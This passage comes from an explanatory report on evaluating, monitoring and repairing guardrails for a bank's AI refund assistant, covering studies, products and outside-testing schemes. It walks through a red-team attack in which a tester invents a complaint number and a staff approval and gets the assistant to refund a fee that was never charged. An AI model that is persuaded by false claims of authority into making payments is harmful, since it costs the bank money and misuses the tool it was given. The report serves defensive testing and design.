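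Finally, the bank can plant test cases by sending known frauds through the live assistant from test accounts. The payment software recognises these accounts and pays nothing. This measures the recall of the system customers use, including the effect of any configuration faults, but only for frauds the bank already knows about.

### CorrectGuard: checking verdicts that nobody may read

Some organisations have promised that no employee will read their customers' messages, so they can't label samples of live traffic. If they buy a guardrail as a service, they may also receive only its verdicts and not its scores. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a second model could estimate, from the message and the verdict, whether the verdict was right. The second model learned from public, labelled datasets, so nobody had to read private messages.

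The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used three open-weight guard models as stand-ins for commercial ones and 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. They held out each dataset in turn and used the others to prepare the evaluator, so that it always faced unfamiliar material. The simplest alternative is to assume that every verdict is right, which is correct as often as the guard model is. The best results came from GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples:

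| Guard model | Accuracy if every verdict is assumed right | Accuracy of best evaluator | Datasets on which it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being more capable than the models it was checking. When a verdict can only be "harmful" or "harmless", predicting that it is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. Comparing the method with GPT-5.4 judging the messages directly would show how much the method adds.

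The evaluators also made some estimates worse. A fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model was less accurate than trusting every verdict, by 2.3 points for Qwen3Guard and 0.9 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The best evaluator did not improve the estimates for Granite on two datasets. One of them was OpenOrca, which has the mix closest to the bank's traffic because it contains only harmless requests.

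If wrong verdicts are rare, most of an evaluator's flags will be mistakes, as with the filter's own blocks. In the earlier example of a million requests, about 10,100 verdicts were wrong. An evaluator that flagged 70% of those and 5% of the correct verdicts would flag about 56,600 in total, and only one in eight of those flags would be justified.

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is better for ranking verdicts than for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy. Where evaluators gave probabilities, their average confidence differed from their accuracy by at least 20 points, so the bank couldn't average those probabilities to get an error rate. The researchers could keep 24% to 36% of verdicts at a 10% error rate by accepting only those in which the best evaluator had the highest confidence. The bank could send the rest to a stronger check, though it is very unlikely to accept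 a 10% error rate for refunds.

They also tested a stricter setting in which even the evaluator couldn't read the message and received only a noisy numerical fingerprint of it. At the same 10% error rate, that evaluator could keep fewer than 2% of the verdicts from two of the three guard models. The fingerprint protected the customer's privacy but left out most of the information the evaluator needed.

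### New customers, new attacks or a new version

The block rate alone doesn't show why it changed. Suppose the share of requests that the bank's filter blocks rises from 1.2% to 1.8% in a week. The bank may have launched a student account and gained new customers who ask about scams. Attackers may have started a new campaign. Or the model or a guardrail may have changed without anyone telling the bank.

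Two other charts can separate them. The first plots the verdicts on a fixed set of test messages that the bank reruns every day. The second plots the subjects, misses and false blocks in a weekly random sample of live requests, which the bank labels.

| Cause | Fixed test messages | Labelled live sample |
|---|---|---|
| Different users | Same verdicts | New subjects, perhaps more false blocks |
| Different attacks | Same verdicts | New kinds of harmful request, perhaps more misses |
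| Changed model or guardrail | Different verdicts | Different errors on familiar requests |

For example, if the filter blocked three of 300 harmless test messages last week and blocks nine of the same 300 now, the new students can't be the reason. The bank should repeat the run to check that the difference isn't random. If the verdicts on the test messages haven't changed, the traffic has probably changed, and the bank can use the labelled sample to see whether the new requests come from students or fraudsters.

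Traces can reveal some silent changes because NeMo Guardrails can log both the model the application requested and the one that responded. But a provider can also change a model without renaming it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes from outside. Every two weeks, they sent Wikipedia text on 421 topics to OpenAI's moderation service and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers could only guess at the reasons, but new users or attacks couldn't explain the changes because the inputs had stayed the same.

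Changing one component can also disable a guardrail that nobody has touched. Some safety classifiers work on embeddings, lists of numbers that another model produces from the text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated updates to the embedding model by slightly altering these numbers. The classifiers failed sharply once the alteration reached about 1% to 2%. At the largest alteration tested, only 36% of high-confidence predictions were correct, so monitoring confidence scores might not have revealed the failure.

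The block rate may also barely change during a successful attack, because the missed requests look like ordinary passed traffic. Sandoval and Topcu therefore monitor passed and blocked requests separately. Small classifiers use the guard model's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, so the bank must run the guard model itself. An increase in estimated errors among passed requests suggests more misses, and an increase among blocked requests suggests more false blocks.

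They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by gradually mixing a new category of harm into recorded traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically after about 400 items from the new category had arrived and it made up 11.5% of incoming items. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any new harm. A simpler monitor, which compared the guard model's scores with those from an earlier period, also detected all 100 campaigns, slightly later but with no false alarms. If only one in a thousand of the bank's requests is harmful, these results give it little reason to expect an alarm from either monitor during a small campaign.

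The bank also can't tell from an alarm which verdicts were wrong. In the simulation, repairing the monitoring layer took a median of 600 labelled examples and succeeded in 79 of 100 cases without retraining the guard model. In two of the five sequences of campaigns, the last campaign raised no alarm, so nobody would have known to collect labels.

### Guardrails over months of use

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They trained one on the first month of a ten-month collection of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023, then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4% for a fixed detector at the same false-block rate of 0.1%.

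Retraining the detector on its own verdicts worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. If the detector labels a completely new attack as harmless, it will then train on that wrong label. The experiment also replayed public prompts and assumed that attackers weren't trying to get past this detector, so a live guardrail could deteriorate faster.

Ming and colleagues provide evidence from live use. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to update its guardrail for 15 new kinds of threat. These are the results for two of them, before any updates and after the relevant one:

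| Type of request | Recall before | False-block rate before | Recall after | False-block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 43% | 18% | 99% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97% | 67% | 98% | 1.7% |

The original version missed most of the gambling requests. It caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but only by also blocking two-thirds of the harmless role-play. A chart of recall alone would not have shown these false positives.

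Public benchmarks would not have revealed either, since the guardrail's scores on six of them changed by three points or less between the first version and the last. A fixed test set is good for detecting changes in the guardrail, but to know whether the guardrail is keeping up with new attacks, the bank has to keep adding them to a separate set.

The researchers, some of whom work for Sangfor, chose six of the 15 threats to report in detail. Because they built the tests around known weaknesses, the results don't measure how much harm the product missed overall, but they do show how quickly a company can respond once it has found a problem. LLMs wrote and checked most of the new training examples. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the old manual process.

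The automated process handled 14 of the 15 threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The LLMs were too weak in that language to write good examples, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts. The bank could expect similar trouble with fraud in Welsh, and would need Welsh speakers to write the examples.

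## Turning failures into controls, and who should do the testing

The bank's red team got the assistant to refund a fee that the bank had never charged. A tester invented a complaint number, wrote that staff had already agreed to return a £95 fee, and received the money in three of 20 attempts. The bank now has to choose a fix and test it.

### Five repairs for one finding

In all three successful attempts, the retriever returned the right policy page and the model proposed the refund anyway. The guard model checking the refund tool received the customer's fee records, which listed no £95 fee. It scored the refunds 0.64, 0.71 and 0.77, all below its threshold of 0.80.

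Suppose the assistant also handles 4,000 honest refund requests a month, of which 40 score 0.80 or more and 240 score 0.60 or more. The bank could make any of these changes:

| Repair | The tester's message | A new story about a fee that doesn't exist | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input rule against refund requests that quote a complaint number | Blocked | Mostly missed | Turns away customers with real complaints |
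| Tool-check threshold of 0.60 | Blocked | Missed if it scores below 0.60 | Stops 200 more honest refunds a month |
| Guard model retrained on false claims of approval | Probably blocked | Sometimes missed | May make new mistakes elsewhere |
| Refund tool that accepts only fees in the bank's records | No payment | No payment | Engineering work |
| No automatic refunds | No payment | No payment | 200 hours of staff time a month, at three minutes each |

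The input rule blocks only the attack in the example. An attacker can get around it by calling the number a case reference or mentioning it one message earlier. The lower threshold catches a little more, but the attacker can keep rewording the story until it scores 0.59.

Retraining can cover many similar stories if the bank's examples include other kinds of false authority, such as a branch manager's promise, as well as honest requests that mention real approvals. Most of the models in one test had the same weakness, missing far more violations when Ray added a false claim of administrator approval to them.

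Changing the refund tool fixes the class of failure. At present the model fills in an amount and an account. After the change, it can only give a fee's record number. The payment software then looks up the amount, checks that nobody has already refunded the fee and pays the account that the fee came from. A customer whom the bank correctly charged £35 could still use an invented complaint number to get that fee back, because the fee exists. The guard model still has to judge those cases, but no customer can gain more than she paid, whatever story persuades the model.

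Removing the feature also stops those refunds, although a tired member of staff could still approve one. But it removes much of the reason for having the assistant. The bank might instead remove only goodwill payments, which by definition match no fee and so can't go through the new tool.

To tell a class of failures from a single example, the bank can describe the failure by its outcome, in this case an outgoing payment that matched no fee. It can then ask what an attacker would still need to get the same outcome. The attacker needs a different story to get past the input rule, but would have to alter the bank's records to get past the new tool.

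Ordinary software can't detect some failures. When the assistant coaches a customer in a false hardship claim, the harm is in the wording, so the bank has to rely on the system prompt and a guard model and expect some recurrences. Weak repairs can also be useful temporarily. The bank could add the input rule within an hour while its engineers spend two weeks on the refund tool. It should then delete the rule so that it doesn't keep blocking customers with real complaints.

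### Guardrails generated from failed tests

Some products turn failed tests into guardrails automatically. Promptfoo builds each of its adaptive guardrails from one application's failed tests. An LLM analyzes up to 300 successful attacks, identifies common patterns and writes policies in plain English, such as an instruction to block prompts that try to make the assistant ignore its earlier instructions. Generating the policies takes 10 to 30 seconds. The guardrail then checks each message to the assistant against the policies and up to ten sample attacks, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds.

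Robust Intelligence, which also configures guardrails from its test results, sells its testing and its protection separately but recommends buying both.

The argument for these products is that their controls fit the application. A policy written from the bank's own failures can describe a trick such as an invented complaint number, which a general filter for hate and violence has no category for. The policy can also leave out attacks the assistant already resists, which should reduce false blocks. Promptfoo calls its false-positive rate "minimal" but gives no figure.

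Promptfoo merges similar policies, which can make a rule too broad. In its own example, three narrow rules about role-play become one rule against adopting another persona to get around safety guidelines. The wider rule should catch more variations, but it might also catch a customer who asks the assistant to explain her charges "as if you were my accountant".

A larger problem for the bank is that Promptfoo's adaptive guardrails check only the user's input. From the £95 refund, the product could generate only another rule about messages. It couldn't look up the complaint number or change the refund tool. Robust Intelligence's table of risks marks at least one of its two components as "not applicable" to excessive agency, the risk that the refund tool presents. If the bank used such a product for every repair, it would keep adding rules about wording without fixing the tool.

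The main objection is that rerunning the same attacks doesn't show whether the guardrail will block new ones. Suppose the testers find 120 successful attacks, the bank generates a guardrail from all of them, and a rerun shows that it blocks 114, or 95%. A guardrail that recognised only those 114 messages would get the same score. Promptfoo's troubleshooting advice reflects this dependence on the attacks found in testing. If an attack gets through, the first step is to check whether testing had discovered that pattern.

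### Testing the repair

The bank should set some attacks aside for testing before it generates the guardrail, and it should choose them by method rather than at random. If the 120 attacks cover 24 methods with five wordings each, and the bank holds back 40 at random, about 99% of those will have at least one close relative among the 80 that it uses. The test would then mostly measure whether the guardrail recognises rewordings. Holding back all five wordings of eight methods also gives 40 test attacks, and it shows how well the guardrail handles methods it wasn't built from. For the same reason, a bank with 500 failures should check how closely the 200 that exceed Promptfoo's limit resemble the other 300 before using them as a held-out set.

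Held-out attacks become a less reliable test each time they are used to choose between repairs. Suppose the bank tries five repairs, each of which would stop 60% of new attacks, and picks the one that does best on its 40 held-out attacks. If the five results are independent, the winner will stop about 69% of the held-out attacks on average, with the extra nine percentage points due to luck. The bank needs new attacks to measure the repair it has chosen.

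It also needs new testers. The original ones have spent weeks on complaint numbers and may keep trying variations of them, while someone new might forge a promise from a branch manager within an hour. The bank should still include one person who knows what changed and can look for a way around it.

After repairing a failure, the bank adds the attack to a permanent regression set, which it reruns before every release. Each attack needs many repetitions. The £95 refund attack succeeded in three of 20 attempts, so even if the repair did nothing, there is about a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that the attack would fail in all five of five reruns. With 20 reruns, the chance that it would fail every time drops to about 4%.

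The test set must also contain harmless requests that resemble the attack. A customer might quote a real complaint number to ask about its progress, or to request a refund that staff had actually approved. A repair that blocks these customers has failed, even if it stops every fraud. Promptfoo suggests adding harmless examples when a guardrail blocks too many legitimate messages, but by then the bank has already turned customers away.

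Regression tests are more necessary when guardrails are generated automatically. Promptfoo rewrites its automatic policies at each update, leaving only the manual ones unchanged, and lists a merged or deleted policy as a possible reason for a missed attack. The bank could therefore lose one protection while adding another. It should run the regression tests on the exact combination of components it plans to release, because some updates cause failures only when combined. A perfect score means that old failures have not returned, so the bank should report it separately from the results on new attacks.

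### One supplier for tests and guardrails

Several companies that test AI systems now belong to companies with other products to sell:

| Company acquired | Buyer | Announcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox Labs | Red Hat | 16 December 2025 | Complete when announced |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March 2026 | Conditional when announced, since completed |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | 4 August 2026 | Complete when announced |
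| Virtue AI | Fortinet | August 2026 | Complete when announced |

Red Hat and Anaconda (2026) announced deals they had already completed. OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement that still had to meet closing conditions, but by mid-April Promptfoo described itself in its public code repository as "now part of OpenAI". *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI for Continuous AI Protection*, Pipeline's reprint of Fortinet's announcement, also describes a completed purchase. Virtue AI's law firm, Cooley (2026), confirms that it advised on the deal.

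The buyers' case is partly about speed. If one product finds the £95 refund, stores the trace and writes the new policy, nobody has to convert the attack into another company's format or explain the application to a second supplier. Live traffic can also be a source of new tests. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's red teaming into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, so that developers find problems earlier. An analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies already demand such testing before they give agents access to working systems, and that platforms without it will lose sales.

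The objection is that a company selling both tests and guardrails evaluates its own product, and it benefits if its scanner finds many failures before the sale and few afterwards. According to Anaconda's announcement, Enkrypt AI scanned 25,000 servers that connect AI agents to tools and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities in 73% of the servers, or nearly eight for each one affected. Without a breakdown by severity or a false-alarm rate, a buyer can't tell how many of these vulnerabilities are real and serious.

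A product that combines a guardrail with the tests for it can mislead its buyer even if everyone involved is honest. If the same staff use the same list of attack types to write the tests and train the guardrail, the guardrail won't stop attacks missing from the list, and the tests won't reveal the gap. Buyers may not be able to check the list. For example, Virtue AI's red teaming uses more than 100 proprietary attack algorithms, according to SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*.

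OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo adds another conflict because OpenAI also sells models that the tool tests. A bank choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's might hesitate to use a test that OpenAI owns. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an investment-research page from Sacra, predicts that this loss of trust will matter more than any technical incompatibility. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the testing tool open source and to keep supporting many companies' models.

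Open source helps, since anyone can read the tests and run them on a competing product. But OpenAI still decides which new attacks to pay its staff to develop, and the adaptive guardrails belong to Promptfoo's enterprise product. Red Hat also plans to open-source Chatterbox Labs' technology over time, and still describes the resulting risk metrics as "independent". The metrics may be accurate, but they are no longer independent, because Red Hat now owns the tests and sells the guardrails.

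The company that owns a product may also not employ the people who built it. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that Meta was hiring three of Virtue AI's founders and other members of its team. Fortinet bought Virtue AI two months later. Attack methods go out of date, so a customer should ask who now maintains them.

The bank can use different arrangements for different purposes. A combined product is sensible for finding and repairing faults day to day, when speed matters most and a biased score does little harm. But to decide whether to release the assistant, the bank needs a result from testers who don't sell the guardrail.

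### Singapore's trial of outside testing

Singapore has tried outside testing on a fairly large scale. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and published its findings that May. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the application itself, not only the underlying model.

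Most of the applications were for staff, and only five served the public. Firms typically ran a few hundred test cases, although two ran tens of thousands or more. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a bank could easily do that much work before a major release.

Testers in 13 of the 17 projects had difficulty finding suitable test data, the most common problem reported. Public benchmarks rarely fitted the application, so testers used historical records or wrote their own cases, including simulations of unusual but innocent users. The summary lists application-specific data as the most common source of tests, but the chart shows ten projects using simulation and nine using application-specific data. Five projects faced confidentiality or security restrictions, and four lacked detailed traces from inside the application.

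Access to the applications' internal steps helped the testers. Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. Comparing its final recommendations with a doctor's would have shown only whether they were right, so the testing firm Softserve added two tests. It compared the facts that the model had extracted with a list checked by experts, and it ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what the recommendation should be. If the facts were right but the recommendation was wrong, the fault had to be in the later step. Both tests used ordinary scripts rather than an LLM judge. In another project, the testing firm Advai improved its attacks on a fact-checking service by studying how one step passed its work to the next. The bank should likewise give outside testers access to its traces as well as its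 chat window.

The pilot shows that outside testing is practical, but not how much safer it makes an application. The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the report contains no pass rates. Nobody compared the outside testers' findings with what each organisation would have found alone. Only three of the applications used an LLM to direct an agent's work, so the pilot offers limited experience with applications like the refund assistant.

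The testers were also "outside" only in the sense that they had not built or deployed the application. One of the two firms that tested Changi Airport's chatbot was Guardrails AI, which makes guardrails. Its co-founder wrote a guest essay for the report, recommending simulation tests before release and guardrails afterwards. The essay contains the same mistaken estimate of 10,000 prompts as IMDA's guidelines, so buyers should check outside experts' calculations too.

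Participants asked for an accreditation scheme and for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Nobody has settled how to judge the testers. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists how assurance providers can demonstrate competence and independence among the questions still to be explored. For now, the bank could give two firms the same version of the assistant and see how far their findings agree.

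### Harm without an attacker

Some lawyers think that focusing on guardrails and attacks misses most of the risk. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, argues that guardrails catch obviously bad content, while legal liability usually depends on context. An assistant can give plausible but wrong financial guidance, or treat some groups of people worse than others, without using a forbidden word. Red teaming doesn't fill the gap, in their view, because it studies malicious users and most users aren't malicious. All three work for Luminos.AI, two of them in legal automation, so they may have a commercial interest in the wider testing they recommend.

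The bank's assistant could easily fail in this way. If it answers 20,000 questions a month about refund deadlines and gets 1% of them wrong, it misinforms 200 customers who never attacked it. It might also pay 90% of valid claims written in fluent English but only 80% of equally valid claims written in awkward English. That difference appears only when someone compares many similar cases, so checking a single refund can't reveal it.

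Burt and colleagues describe guardrails too narrowly, though. Their account fits keyword lists and toxicity filters well, but a check that compares an answer with the policy page can catch a wrong deadline stated in inoffensive language. They mention such grounding checks but dismiss them as technically limited. Red teaming is not always about malice either, since IMDA includes testers who act as ordinary or confused users. In the Singapore pilot, most organisations chose to examine the risk of inaccurate or incomplete answers, which arises in ordinary use.

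The argument does apply to an organisation that installs a content filter, runs a jailbreak scanner and does nothing else. The bank can avoid this by having its complaints staff grade a random sample of everyday questions and answers, and by submitting claims that differ only in how well the customer writes.

### What a buyer should ask to see

Burt and colleagues advise legal teams to ask what a guardrail doesn't cover, how consistent it is, what evidence shows that it works and what happens when it fails. A supplier can answer all of that with reassuring prose, so the bank should ask for records:

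- The results on attacks that played no part in building or tuning the guardrail, with an explanation of how the supplier chose them.
- The number of the bank's own harmless messages that the guardrail blocked, and the number tested. A percentage alone could come from 50 messages.
- The exact version and settings under test, and every change since.
- The attacks that still work. If a supplier has none to show, its testers may have stopped too early.
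- The names of whoever wrote the attacks, graded the results and paid for the work, and whether any of them sells guardrails or models.
- The findings that no guardrail should fix. For the £95 refund, a good report would tell the bank to change its payment tool, even though the supplier earns nothing from that advice.
- A contract that lets the bank hire another tester, give that tester full access and keep its attacks, traces and regression set if it changes supplier.
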